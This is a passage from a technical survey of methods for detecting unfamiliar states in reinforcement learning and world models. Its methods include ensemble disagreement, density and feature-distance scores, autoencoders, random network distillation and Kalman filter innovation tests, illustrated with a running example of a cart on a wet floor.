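Researchers who want reliable disagreement therefore train for it. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) describes earlier methods that add a term to the loss to push each pair of ensemble members to disagree on a separate set of unfamiliar examples. Choosing those examples requires guessing what kind of novelty will occur. The paper proposes a method that does not need the separate set. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) reports another problem with large models, whose epistemic uncertainty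 can collapse.

*Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, disagreement between models stays above a fixed positive level for inputs outside the support of the training data.

The five models still agree when the floor is wet but looks dry. The cart's position, speed and command are all familiar, so the models again predict 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0 m/s, with a variance of 0.004. The true speed is 3.0 m/s, so the error is about 16 times the standard deviation of the predictions. A hundred models would make the same error, because they would all have learned the right answer for dry floors.

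Adding wet floors to the training data wouldn't make the models disagree either. The cart can't sense water before it pushes, so the same inputs would sometimes lead to 2.0 m/s and sometimes to 3.0 m/s. The uncertainty about the floor is therefore aleatoric, and every model would learn to predict a wide spread.

### Flagging unfamiliar states in reinforcement learning

In 2019, Sedlmeier and colleagues trained an agent to cross a small grid from the left half to a goal in the right half, then tested it with start and goal swapped. Each ensemble had ten output layers on a shared network, and the score was the spread in their estimates of the chosen action's return. The members therefore estimated value, whereas those of a world model's ensemble would predict the next state. Throughout training, the spread was larger in the swapped grid than in the original. Monte Carlo dropout showed no consistent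 difference, and at some stages its spread was larger in the original grid.

In their 2020 study, Sedlmeier and colleagues varied the size of the change. In the moon lander game, they moved the landing pad step by step from its training position in the upper left towards the lower right. In the grid, they shifted the start and goal areas. They report F1 scores, which combine the detection rate with the share of alarms that were correct and equal 1 for a perfect detector.

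| Method | F1 on the grid | F1 on the moon lander |
|---|---|---|
| Ensembles | 0.674 to 0.958 | up to 0.903 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.020 to 0.738 | 0.280 to 0.484 |

The ensembles' scores generally rose with the size of the change, but dropout's did not. To explain this, Sedlmeier and colleagues cite work on image classification in which the networks that dropout produced had less capacity and were less varied than separately trained ones.

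The ensembles did well here on one kind of novelty. The network received the pad's coordinates as inputs, so each shift gave it unfamiliar numbers. When Prashant and colleagues changed a robot's motor strength instead, a similar detector did worse than chance.

*Policy entropy* offers an alternative that needs no ensemble. Many policies output a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ for each action, and the entropy

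$$H(\pi(s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

measures how evenly the probability is spread. With the lander's four actions, it is 1.39 if all are equally likely and 0.17 if one has 97% and the others 1% each. Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, reasoned that training makes a policy decisive in the states it meets, so high entropy should indicate an unfamiliar state.

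They trained 40 policies on CoinRun, each on four levels, and kept the eight that reached the maximum return. On new levels, the median AUROC was only 0.63, while three general-purpose novelty detectors had medians between 0.65 and 0.69. Copies of the policies saved after their first training update had a median of 0.74. They hypothesize that the early network responds to general features of the images and that further training narrows its response to whatever earns reward. An engineer using the early copy would have to run a nearly untrained network alongside the deployed one.

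The method also shares a weakness with ensembles. Training lowers the entropy in familiar states but does nothing to raise it elsewhere. The argument of Hein and colleagues suggests that a softmax policy may become even more confident far from its training data.

### Ending or penalising imagined trajectories

Two 2020 methods for learning from recorded data used the spread of an ensemble's predictions during training to keep a policy away from regions where its model might be wrong.

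One was MOReL, with its penalised halt state for unknown pairs of state and action. In place of the guaranteed accuracy that defines a known pair in theory, Kidambi and colleagues used the disagreement among four models. Their program treats a pair as unknown if the largest gap between any two predictions,

$$\mathrm{disc}(s,a) = \max_{i,j}\,\lVert f_i(s,a) - f_j(s,a)\rVert,$$

exceeds a threshold. For the cart's five models, the largest gap is 0.2 m/s on familiar ground and 2.5 m/s in the untried state, so a threshold of 0.5 m/s would end the second trajectory.

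MOReL got the best result in 12 of 20 combinations of simulated robot and dataset, while the next best method did so in five. Without the halt state, performance on several robots fell quickly after a few hundred training steps, which suggests that the policy was exploiting the model's errors. With the halt state, the return in the model never rose far above the real return.

The other method, which Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, developed at the same time, subtracts a penalty from the reward at each step:

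$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a).$$

If $u(s,a)$ is at least as large as the model's error everywhere, and $\lambda$ is large enough to convert that error into lost return, then the penalised return in the model is a lower bound on the real return. A policy with a high penalised return in the model will then also do well in reality.

Yu and colleagues had no such bound on the error, so they based the penalty on the largest standard deviation that any member of the ensemble predicts. This measures the noise each model predicts rather than disagreement between models. If each of the cart's models predicts a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s in the untried state, the penalty is as small as on familiar ground, even though the predictions are up to 2.5 m/s apart. The penalty helps only where the networks also predict more noise. According to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles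 for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), this was the only estimator Yu and colleagues tried, and researchers later put other ensemble-based measures into the same algorithm.

Yu and colleagues argue that a penalty has an advantage over a halt state because it lets the policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar ground. In one test, the data showed a simulated two-legged robot running, and the new task was to jump while running. With the penalty, MOPO reached a return of 4,017, compared with 2,971 for the same kind of method without it and 1,809 for the best recorded episode. On a broader set of 12 datasets, however, Kidambi and colleagues report average scores of 64 for MOReL and 37 for MOPO, where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert.

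Both ideas are still in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO to train policies for physical robots, and *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) lists other methods that use disagreement to weight, mask or cut short imagined rollouts. But the 2020 tests used the same physics in the recorded data and in the evaluation. They exposed the policies to states and actions for which there was little data, but not to changes in the physics, such as a different floor or a worn motor.

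### Rollouts that drift back to familiar ground

MOReL and MOPO model physical quantities such as joint angles. Many newer world models instead predict latent states learned from images, and researchers have applied disagreement to these models too. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tests whether disagreement still tracks error in these models.

They used the *recurrent state-space model*, the latent world model in earlier versions of Dreamer, on four simulated control tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a cheetah, a hopper and a walker move. For each task, they trained the model with five random seeds and added an ensemble of five networks that predict the next latent state. They generated 50-step rollouts from 1,000 random starts per training run and picked starting states with very low and very high disagreement. To measure the true error, they decoded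 the latent states into body positions and compared these with the result of the same actions in the physics simulator.

In imagined rollouts, the error in body position grew from both familiar and unfamiliar starts. Disagreement, however, stayed low from familiar starts, and from unfamiliar ones it began high but soon fell to the same low level. The model also systematically predicted higher rewards than the simulator gave.

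Berger and colleagues attribute this to an *attractor*, a region of latent states that the training data cover well and that the model's predictions tend to move towards. For example, the cart's world model might start from an aisle it has never seen and, within a few steps, predict views of an ordinary aisle. All five networks would agree about what follows in an ordinary aisle. Each predicts only the next step from the current latent state, so their disagreement can't show that the rollout reached that state by mistake. Because successful behaviour is common in the later training data, the familiar region may also have high rewards, which would explain the optimism.

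The evidence for the attractor is weaker than the evidence for the growing error. It comes from two-dimensional plots of the latent states, and Berger and colleagues call it qualitative. Selecting starting states for their high disagreement would also make the disagreement score fall somewhat afterwards, through regression to the mean, but that effect can't explain why disagreement stayed low while the error grew.

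This failure is most harmful to planning and long forecasts. A planner compares imagined futures before acting, with no new observations to correct them. If the rollouts drift towards familiar, high-reward states, a bad plan can look safe and rewarding, and a halt or penalty based on model disagreement won't rule it out. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* addresses this by carrying uncertainty from one imagined step to the next instead of recomputing it from scratch at each step.

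A monitor that takes in a new observation at every step is less exposed to this problem. Each observation pulls the latent state back towards what the sensors show, and the monitor only has to predict one step ahead. When Berger and colleagues supplied observations at every step, predictions from familiar starting states stayed accurate, and the large initial error from unfamiliar ones shrank.

### When observations don't help

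The drift may not occur in every latent world model. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) studied a model that predicts the features of a fixed, pretrained image encoder, using a simulated task in which a disc pushes a T-shaped block across a surface. Disagreement among three predictors kept rising over 50 imagined steps, but it tracked the physical error less closely. The rank correlation between the two, which would be 1 if both put the cases in the same order, fell from 0.56 one step ahead to 0.22 by step 15.

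Khan and Šiljak also used the predictors as a monitor, each time predicting one step ahead from the last three real frames. They then made the floor slippery, so the block kept sliding after a push. Compared with otherwise identical runs on the normal floor, the physical error was 2.79 times as large, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times its normal value. An alarm sounded in 5% of normal runs but only 2% of slippery ones. Changing the lighting, which did not affect the physics, raised disagreement by 13%.

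This is worse than the cart's situation before its push, because here the input contained evidence that the floor was slippery. A separate classifier could distinguish the slippery sequences from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.77. But the predictors did not use the block's motion. When Khan and Šiljak removed all motion by replacing the earlier frames with copies of the current one, the prediction error on the slippery floor changed by less than 3%. In the training data the block moved only while the disc touched it, so the current frame and the action were nearly enough to predict the next frame.

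A more varied ensemble would therefore probably not help, since its members can't disagree about something none of them uses. Khan and Šiljak expect that training with several levels of friction would fix this case, but the next deployment may differ in something else the training data held constant. Their experiment covers one simulated task, and their three predictors were trained for only about 5% as many steps as the published model, although that model didn't use the block's motion either. The slippery floor could still be detected from prediction error, since the gap between the prediction and the frame that then arrived roughly doubled.

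## Scoring how unlike the training data an observation is

A *novelty score* directly measures how unlike the training data an observation is, whereas an ensemble detects unfamiliarity indirectly, through disagreement among its members. A novelty score doesn't require a world model, so engineers can also use it with policies trained in hand-built simulators. Most novelty scores are based on an estimated density, a distance between features, a reconstruction error, or one network's error in predicting another's output.

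### Estimated density

A natural approach is to estimate the probability density $p(x)$ of the training observations and treat low density as a sign of novelty. The score is

$$s(x) = -\log p(x).$$

Suppose the cart's speeds in training follow a bell curve with a mean of 1.5 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s. The score is 0.23 at 1.5 m/s and 8.23 at 3.5 m/s, which is four standard deviations above the mean.

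Images need a more flexible model, such as a *normalising flow*. This is an invertible network $f$ that converts an image into an equally long list of numbers. Training shapes it so that, for familiar images, these numbers look like independent draws from a standard bell curve. The density of an image is then

$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|,$$

where $p_Z$ is the density of the bell-curve draws and the determinant measures how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$. For the cart's speed, $f(x) = (x - 1.5)/0.5$ would do. It stretches distances by a factor of 2, so the density at $x$ is twice the standard bell curve's density at $f(x)$.

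Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that these densities can be higher for images unlike the training data than for images like it. They trained a flow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. The house numbers got a higher density than CIFAR-10 photographs held out of training. The same happened when they trained on images of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. The table gives the averages in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density.

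| Training images | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Clothing | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

Each colour photograph contains 3,072 numbers, so a gap of 1.075 bits per dimension means the model assigns a typical house-number image about $2^{3300}$ times the density of a typical familiar photograph. Two other kinds of generative model also assigned higher density to the unfamiliar house numbers. Kim and Yoon (2026) report in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* that the AUROC for this pair of collections can fall below 0.10.

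Reversing the score isn't a solution, because it would fail for a flow trained on images of house numbers. Such a flow doesn't give images of animals and vehicles a higher density than its training images.

### Why unfamiliar images can have high densities

Part of the explanation is that random draws rarely land where the density is highest. In the flow's 3,072 coordinates, the density is highest where every coordinate is zero. Almost all random draws lie about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ units from that point, where the density is far lower but there is vastly more space. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed a test that also rejects images whose density is unusually high. It detected the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult cases.

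*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the failure is most common when the new data are simpler than the training data. Kim and Yoon work from a formula that shows why. Let $P$ be the distribution of the training data, $Q$ that of the new data and $p_\theta$ the model. $H$ is entropy, and $D_{KL}$ is a measure of mismatch that is zero when two distributions agree. Then

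$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta] = D_{KL}(Q\|p_\theta) - D_{KL}(P\|p_\theta) + H(Q) - H(P).$$

Detection requires the left side to be positive. If the new data vary much less than the training data, $H(Q) - H(P)$ can make it negative even when the model is perfect. Suppose the cart's motor jams and holds its speed at 1.75 m/s, give or take 0.05. The average novelty score is then 0.36, compared with 0.73 in normal driving, because every reading is an ordinary speed and only the lack of variation is unusual.

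Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, explain the same failure by noting that a region can have high density but too little volume to hold much probability. For example, a three-dimensional model might put 99.9% of its probability in a thin disc about 1 unit across and 0.1% in a distant needle about 1 unit long. If both are 0.0001 units thick, the centre of the needle is ten times as dense as the centre of the disc, yet only one sample in 1,000 lands in the needle. Simple images resemble the needle because they vary in fewer ways. Kamkari and colleagues therefore accept an image as familiar only if its density is high and the model's distribution extends in many directions around it. This test matched or beat the best earlier methods that used the same generative models.

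Kim and Yoon address this by adding random noise to each image before computing its density, with more noise for images that a separate pretrained network measures as less similar to the training set. This improved the ranking across ten pairs of image collections. The method worked about as well when the flow received only the noise. In that version, the flow's only information about the image comes from the pretrained network's similarity measure, so the density adds little information of its own.

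Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, raise a more basic objection. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an observation is new are proportional to

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{new})}{p(x \mid \text{familiar})}.$$

A density model of the training data supplies only the denominator of the ratio. The numerator is the density of new observations, which nobody knows when they are truly novel. Density also depends on the choice of variable. If a cart uses all speeds between 0 and 2 m/s equally often, every speed in that range has the same density, but the density of its kinetic energy is highest near zero. The ratio stays the same because changing the variable scales both densities equally.

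### Distance between features

Another family of scores compares observations by their *features*, the numbers in one of a network's last layers. The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far an observation's features $e(x)$ are from the centre of the training features, relative to the usual spread in each direction. If the training data fall into classes with centres $\mu_c$ and a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the squared distance to the nearest centre is

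$$s(x) = \min_c\, (e(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (e(x)-\mu_c).$$

Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1 in training. An observation one unit off in the first feature scores 1, and one that is one unit off in the second scores 100.

No score computed from a network's features can detect a new observation if the network gives it the same features as a familiar one. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance, because training had not required the classifier to separate cats from dogs and their features overlapped. A world model's encoder can fail in the same way, as happened when one gave Hansen and Wang's unseen maze the walls of a familiar one.

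Larger networks discard less information. To estimate the best possible result, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and new images. Even with features from a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, its AUROC was below 0.95 on a hard test set. A non-linear classifier might do somewhat better, so this isn't a strict limit.

Irrelevant features cause errors too. Li and colleagues found that keeping only the directions that best separated new images from familiar ones raised the AUROC by more than 0.10 on average. But they needed examples of the new images to choose those directions, and the directions that worked best for one collection of new images made other collections harder to detect.

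The distance can also respond to changes that don't affect the task. *EgoOddball* (2026) describes a pilot study with 20 recorded episodes of a robot pushing a chair, half of which ended in failure. The score was the average distance from a camera frame's features to those of the five most similar frames from successful episodes. Darkening, blurring or partly covering the images raised the score but made it worse at separating failures from successes.

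On the original images the score's AUROC was 0.94, but this figure also needs caution, because lighting may explain part of it. The failures were mostly in brighter images. Using darkness alone to predict failure gave an AUROC of 0.22, so using brightness would have given 0.78.

### Reconstruction error

An *autoencoder* compresses an observation with an encoder $g$ and rebuilds it with a decoder $h$. Training minimises the difference between the original and the copy, so a poor copy suggests that the observation is unfamiliar. For an observation of $n$ numbers, the score is

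$$s(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (x_j - \hat x_j)^2, \qquad \hat x = h(g(x)).$$

Suppose the cart measures the speed of its left and right wheels, which always agree in training. An autoencoder that compresses the two readings into one number can learn to store their average. If one wheel slips and the readings are 1 and 3 m/s, the autoencoder reconstructs them as 2 and 2, and the score is 1. But it reconstructs readings of 100 and 100 m/s perfectly, so the score is 0, although the cart has never moved nearly that fast.

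Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that this is a general property of linear autoencoders. The best linear autoencoder projects each observation onto the few directions in which the training data vary most. If the columns of $V$ are these directions, as perpendicular unit vectors, then $V^\top V$ is the identity matrix. Any observation of the form $a = cV^\top$ therefore comes back unchanged:

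$$aVV^\top = cV^\top V V^\top = cV^\top = a.$$

The coefficients $c$ have no size limit, so an observation can be arbitrarily far from the training data and still have zero error. Bouman and Heskes construct a non-linear example with ReLU units, and their experiments show similar failures on synthetic data and real images. These failures can also occur between two clusters of training data.

Reconstruction error can help a planner stay within its world model's training data. In Jing and Boularias (2025), *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, the planner samples sequences of actions, the world model predicts the latent states $z_i$ that would follow, and an autoencoder trained on the same recordings tries to reconstruct them. The cost of a sequence is

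$$L = L_g + w\sum_i L_r(z_i),$$

where $L_g$ is the distance between the final predicted state and the goal, $L_r$ is the reconstruction error and $w$ is a weight. Suppose one plan ends 1.0 from the goal with a total reconstruction error of 4.0, and another ends 1.5 from it with an error of 0.5. With $w = 0$ the planner picks the first plan. With $w = 0.25$ the costs are 2.0 and about 1.6, so it picks the second.

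Jing and Boularias tested this with a simulated robot arm that arranges loose particles, rope or cloth, and measured how far the result was from the goal. The table shows how much this distance changed compared with planning without the penalty.

| Weight $w$ | Particles | Rope | Cloth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | +8% | −27% | −20% |
| 0.25 | −7% | −18% | −42% |
| 0.375 | −6% | −16% | −11% |
| 0.5 | −1% | −7% | −34% |

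The penalty usually helped, but each figure comes from only five scenes, and the jumps in the cloth results suggest a lot of noise. The main comparison also uses the best weight for each task, which overstates the method's benefit.

Jing and Boularias acknowledge that the penalty steers the planner away from all unseen states, including useful ones. The search for low costs may also lead the planner to unfamiliar states that the autoencoder happens to copy well, like the 100 m/s readings. And the penalty applies to predicted states, so it can't detect that the real floor has become slippery.

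### Failing to imitate a random network

*Random network distillation* is a method that Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, invented to reward agents for exploring new places. It works as follows:

1. Create a *target network* $f_t$ with random weights and never train it.
2. Train a *predictor network* $f_p$ to reproduce the target's outputs on the training observations.
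3. For a new observation, compute the gap between their $m$ outputs:
$$s(x) = \frac{1}{m}\lVert f_t(x) - f_p(x)\rVert^2.$$

If the target outputs $(0.3, -1.2)$ for a familiar aisle and the predictor outputs $(0.3, -1.1)$, the score is 0.005. In an unfamiliar aisle, the target might output $(0.8, 0.5)$ and the predictor $(0.1, -0.4)$, for a score of 0.65.

The target network's outputs are arbitrary, but they are a fixed function of the observation, so the predictor never has to model a random outcome. A score based on the error in predicting the next image would stay high in front of a television showing static. Burda and colleagues also had to rescale the observations, because otherwise the target network's outputs might hardly vary from one to the next.

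*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for infinitely wide networks, the expected random network distillation score equals the variance of an ensemble's predictions. Random network distillation takes much less compute than an ensemble, and *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) applies it to a robot's encoded observations.

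The predictor's error would not reveal unfamiliar inputs if the predictor learned to imitate the target everywhere. Burda and colleagues tested for this on handwritten digits. They trained the predictor mostly on zeros, with a varying number of examples of another digit, and the error on new images of that digit fell as the number of examples rose. They concluded that ordinary training doesn't generalise well enough to cause this problem.

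*Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple case where the RND score is low in a region with no training data. The training points lay on a circle. The score was high in some areas outside the circle, but in the empty middle it was about as low as on the circle. Similarly, an aisle whose observations fall between those of several known aisles would score as familiar, even though the cart has never been there.

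To explain this, they split the target's outputs into patterns that the predictor finds easier or harder to learn. In their idealised analysis, pattern $i$ contributes to the error in proportion to

$$\left(\frac{\lambda}{\lambda_i + \lambda}\right)^2 q_i,$$

where $\lambda_i$ measures how easily the predictor learns the pattern, $q_i$ is the target's variation along it, and $\lambda$ is a small constant. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the first factor is about 0.0001 for an easy pattern with $\lambda_i = 1$ and 0.83 for a hard one with $\lambda_i = 0.001$. The target and predictor usually have the same architecture, so the target varies mainly along patterns that the predictor finds easy, and little error remains to signal novelty.

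Jeong and colleagues replace the target with random cosine waves, $\sqrt{2}\cos(\omega \cdot x + b)$. Higher-frequency waves are harder to extrapolate, so the score rises closer to the training data. This improved results on several standard reinforcement learning tasks, but an engineer has to choose the frequency, which determines how far from the data an observation must be to count as new.

### Scores from inside a world model

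A generative world model can also supply novelty scores without an extra network. Hansen and Wang studied this with their 350-million-parameter model. Their dataset contains 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, ten of which they kept out of training. They use *hallucination* for predictions that look plausible but depart from reality, and distinguish three kinds:

- In *perceptual* hallucination, the encoder and decoder already misrepresent the current scene.
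- In *action-marginalised* hallucination, the prediction hardly depends on the action.
- In *scene-diverging* hallucination, a rollout goes physically wrong, as when the ball in the video game Pong jumps back into play after a point.

The model produces each latent state by starting from random noise and removing it in several steps. Hansen and Wang compute three scores from this process. The *round-trip error* turns the predicted state $\hat z$ into an image with the decoder $D$ and back into a latent state with the encoder $E$:

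$$u_r = \lVert \hat z - E(D(\hat z))\rVert.$$

The *flow instability* measures how much the model's estimate of the finished state, $\hat x^{(k)}$ after step $k$, still changes in the second half of $K$ steps:

$$u_f = \frac{2}{K}\sum_{k > K/2} \lVert \hat x^{(k)} - \hat x^{(k-1)}\rVert.$$

The *inter-seed variance* is the spread of $N$ predictions that start from different noise, around their mean $\bar z$:

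$$u_s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \lVert \hat z_n - \bar z\rVert^2.$$

Hansen and Wang treat this spread as epistemic uncertainty, but samples from a single model also vary when the outcome itself is random, as it is on gravel. All three scores rise when a lot is moving, so Hansen and Wang divide each score by $m$, the typical change in the latent state per step.

The scores were tested on 9,000 held-out video sequences from the 200 training tasks. Each score had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with the quality of the model's rollouts, so worse rollouts tended to have higher scores. The AUROCs below show how well the scores identified two kinds of failure on the same tasks.

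| Score | Model ignores the action | Rollout diverges |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip error | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Inter-seed variance | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Amount of motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Distance to nearest training data | 0.814 | 0.731 |

The amount of motion alone detects diverging rollouts almost as well as the proposed scores. This is probably because a rollout counts as diverging if it is no better than repeating the last frame, which is hard to beat when little moves.

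These results concern new recordings of familiar tasks. Only the ten unseen tasks test novelty, and for those Hansen and Wang report averages but no correlations or AUROCs. The round-trip error, divided by motion, averaged 3.86 on the unseen tasks and 1.33 on ten training tasks. Rollouts were also much worse on the unseen tasks, scoring 12.4 decibels below the repeated frame, compared with 3.0 above it on the training tasks. The score therefore rises with novelty on average, but these averages don't show how many individual failures it would catch or how many false alarms it would raise.

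The score also doesn't track every change in rollout quality on the unseen tasks. When Hansen and Wang retrained only the dynamics predictor, on data from random actions, the rollouts improved by 1.2 decibels but the score rose from 3.77 to 4.17.

The round-trip error can miss unfamiliar observations because it compares the model's prediction only with itself. If the encoder turns a new maze into a familiar one, the round-trip error can still be zero. Comparing the decoded image with the camera image would reveal the encoder's mistake.

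### Finding the doubtful part of a scene

*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) scores each part of a predicted scene separately, since a single score for the whole scene doesn't show where the problem is. Its world model divides an image into 196 patches and predicts a list of numbers for each one.

They take real transitions, add noise to the true next state, and train a network to point back towards the original. The network thereby learns the *score field* $s_\theta$, the direction in which the density of real next states rises fastest. For a prediction $\hat z_{t+1}$ that follows state $z_t$, the novelty score is

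$$\mathcal{D} = \lVert s_\theta(\hat z_{t+1} \mid z_t)\rVert^2.$$

At a low noise level $\sigma$, the field at a prediction a distance $r$ from the nearest valid state has length about $r/\sigma^2$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, a distance of 0.02 gives a length of 2, and a distance of 0.2 gives 20. The field has one component for each patch, so the longest components mark the patches that would have to change most to reach a valid state.

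In two simulated navigation tasks, Alrasheed and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.69 for detecting wrong predictions, compared with 0.65 and 0.63 for a simple Gaussian density. For locating the wrong patches, the average precisions were 0.71 and 0.87, where guessing would give 0.50. They counted the half of the predictions with the larger errors as wrong, so these figures measure how well the method ranks errors, and some "wrong" predictions may have been harmless. The tests also used the same environments as the training data.

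The field can also correct a prediction by moving it towards the nearest valid state, but this reduced the error by only 6.4% and 3.0%. Much of the remaining error came from predicted states that were valid but wrong.

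## Comparing the model's prediction with what happened

On the wet floor, the cart's model also makes a valid but wrong prediction. It predicts a speed of 2.0 m/s, which is ordinary for the cart, so the prediction looks normal, but the cart is moving at 3.0 m/s. To detect the mistake, a monitor can record the model's prediction, let the agent act, and then measure the difference between the prediction and the sensor readings. This difference is the *prediction error*.

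### Tests on a Kalman filter's innovations

Control engineers have monitored machines in this way for more than 50 years. Their usual tool is the *Kalman filter*, an algorithm that tracks a system's state by combining a model of its motion with noisy measurements. At each step the filter predicts the next measurement $\hat y_k$, compares it with the actual measurement $y_k$, and corrects its estimate of the state. The gap is the *innovation*:

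$$\nu_k = y_k - \hat y_k.$$

The filter also calculates how large this gap should be. Let $P_k$ be the covariance of the error in the predicted state, $C$ the matrix that converts a state into a measurement, and $R$ the covariance of the sensor noise. The expected covariance of the innovation is then

$$S_k = C P_k C^\top + R,$$

and the *normalised innovation squared* measures the gap relative to it:

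$$\epsilon_k = \nu_k^\top S_k^{-1} \nu_k.$$

If the model is right and the noise follows a bell curve, $\epsilon_k$ has a chi-squared distribution whose average equals the number of measured quantities. Engineers can run the test using only the measurements, without knowing the true state (*Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization*, 2023).

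Suppose the cart's predicted speed has a variance of 0.0064 and its speed sensor adds 0.0036. The innovation should have a variance of 0.01, or a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s. On a dry floor, the score exceeds 6.63 on 1% of steps. On the wet floor, the gap is 1.0 m/s, so the score is $1.0^2/0.01 = 100$. If the cart were on gravel and its filter predicted an innovation standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, the same gap would score only 4 and raise no alarm at that threshold.

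The scaling works only if the filter's noise estimates are right. A persistently high average can mean that the predictions are biased, but *Invariant Extended Kalman Filtering Using Two Position Receivers for Extended Pose Estimation* (2021) notes that it can also mean the filter underestimates the error.

Small changes take longer to detect. If the floor is damp and every push leaves the cart 0.1 m/s faster than predicted, the gap is one standard deviation, and a single push exceeds the 1% threshold only about 6% of the time. Averaged over 25 pushes, however, the gap would be about 0.02 m/s from noise alone, compared with about 0.1 m/s on the damp floor. Willsky (1984) explains in *Detection of Abrupt Changes in Dynamic Systems* that a longer window collects more information but delays the response.

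According to Willsky, *An innovations approach to fault detection and diagnosis in dynamic systems* (Mehra and Peschon, 1971) proposed both chi-squared tests and whiteness tests on the innovations. A whiteness test checks whether successive innovations are uncorrelated, as they should be if the model accounts for everything predictable. On the damp floor, the innovations would eventually fail this test because about 84% of them would be positive.

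Many tracking systems discard measurements with very high scores as probable sensor glitches. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) shows that discarding them distorts the test if engineers apply it only to the measurements they kept. For a single measured quantity, a cut-off that rejects 5% of normal readings lowers the average score of the rest from 1 to 0.76. On the wet floor, such a system would discard the reading of 3.0 m/s and keep tracking the cart as if it were moving at 2.0 m/s.

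Engineers can also build detectors for particular faults. Willsky describes a bank of Kalman filters, each with a model of a different condition, and a method that compares the innovations with the pattern each fault would produce. These designs can help distinguish a faulty speed sensor from a slippery floor, but engineers have to list the faults first. The plain innovation test needs only a model of normal operation, so it can detect a change that nobody listed, though it can't identify the cause. In Willsky's experience, detectors designed for one kind of fault often caught others, because any detectable change creates a systematic gap between prediction and observation.

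### Evidence from the world, but only after the action

Checks on the model alone can't reveal that the world has changed. *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Or, 2026) tests a monitor that compares a proposed sequence of motions with a learned transition model before a robot carries it out. On a simulated pushing task, the gap between proposal and model distinguished 700 normal sequences from 5,250 deliberately distorted ones with an AUROC of 0.982. The monitor is good at finding proposals that contradict the model. But a plan for the wet floor can agree perfectly with a model of dry floors, and only the measured speed will show that both are wrong.

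That measurement arrives after the push, so an alarm based on it can prevent a second bad push but not the first. Suppose the cart can brake from 2.0 m/s in 1.0 m on a dry floor. From 3.0 m/s it needs 2.25 m with the same braking force, and 4.5 m if the water halves that force. If a shelf stands 2 m ahead, even an immediate alarm comes too late to prevent a collision.

A cautious agent could test the floor with a gentle push, but gentle pushes provide less evidence. If the model predicts 0.2 m/s and the cart reaches 0.3 m/s, the 0.1 m/s gap is only one standard deviation if the noise is unchanged. The cart would need about ten such pushes to reduce the noise in the average gap to 0.03 m/s. Testing also doesn't help when even a small action is irreversible, such as releasing a parcel from a drone.

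Prediction errors can also be harmless, as when a world model fails to predict a repainted wall. Conversely, a monitor that compares latent states can miss an encoder's mistake, such as the misread maze in Hansen and Wang, because the prediction and the encoded observation may agree even though both are wrong.

### Learning which transitions are normal

A world model lets engineers run this kind of test without writing equations of motion. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) predicts several future states and rewards, then averages the gaps between them and the outcomes. These gaps stay nearly constant once the world model is fully trained, so the method uses a simple threshold on each. *PATCH* (2026) applies innovation monitoring to latent descriptions of image patches in robot manipulation.

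The difference between predicted and actual reward could reveal failures that leave the physics unchanged, such as an agent running past the coin in CoinRun, but only if the system can measure the reward during deployment.

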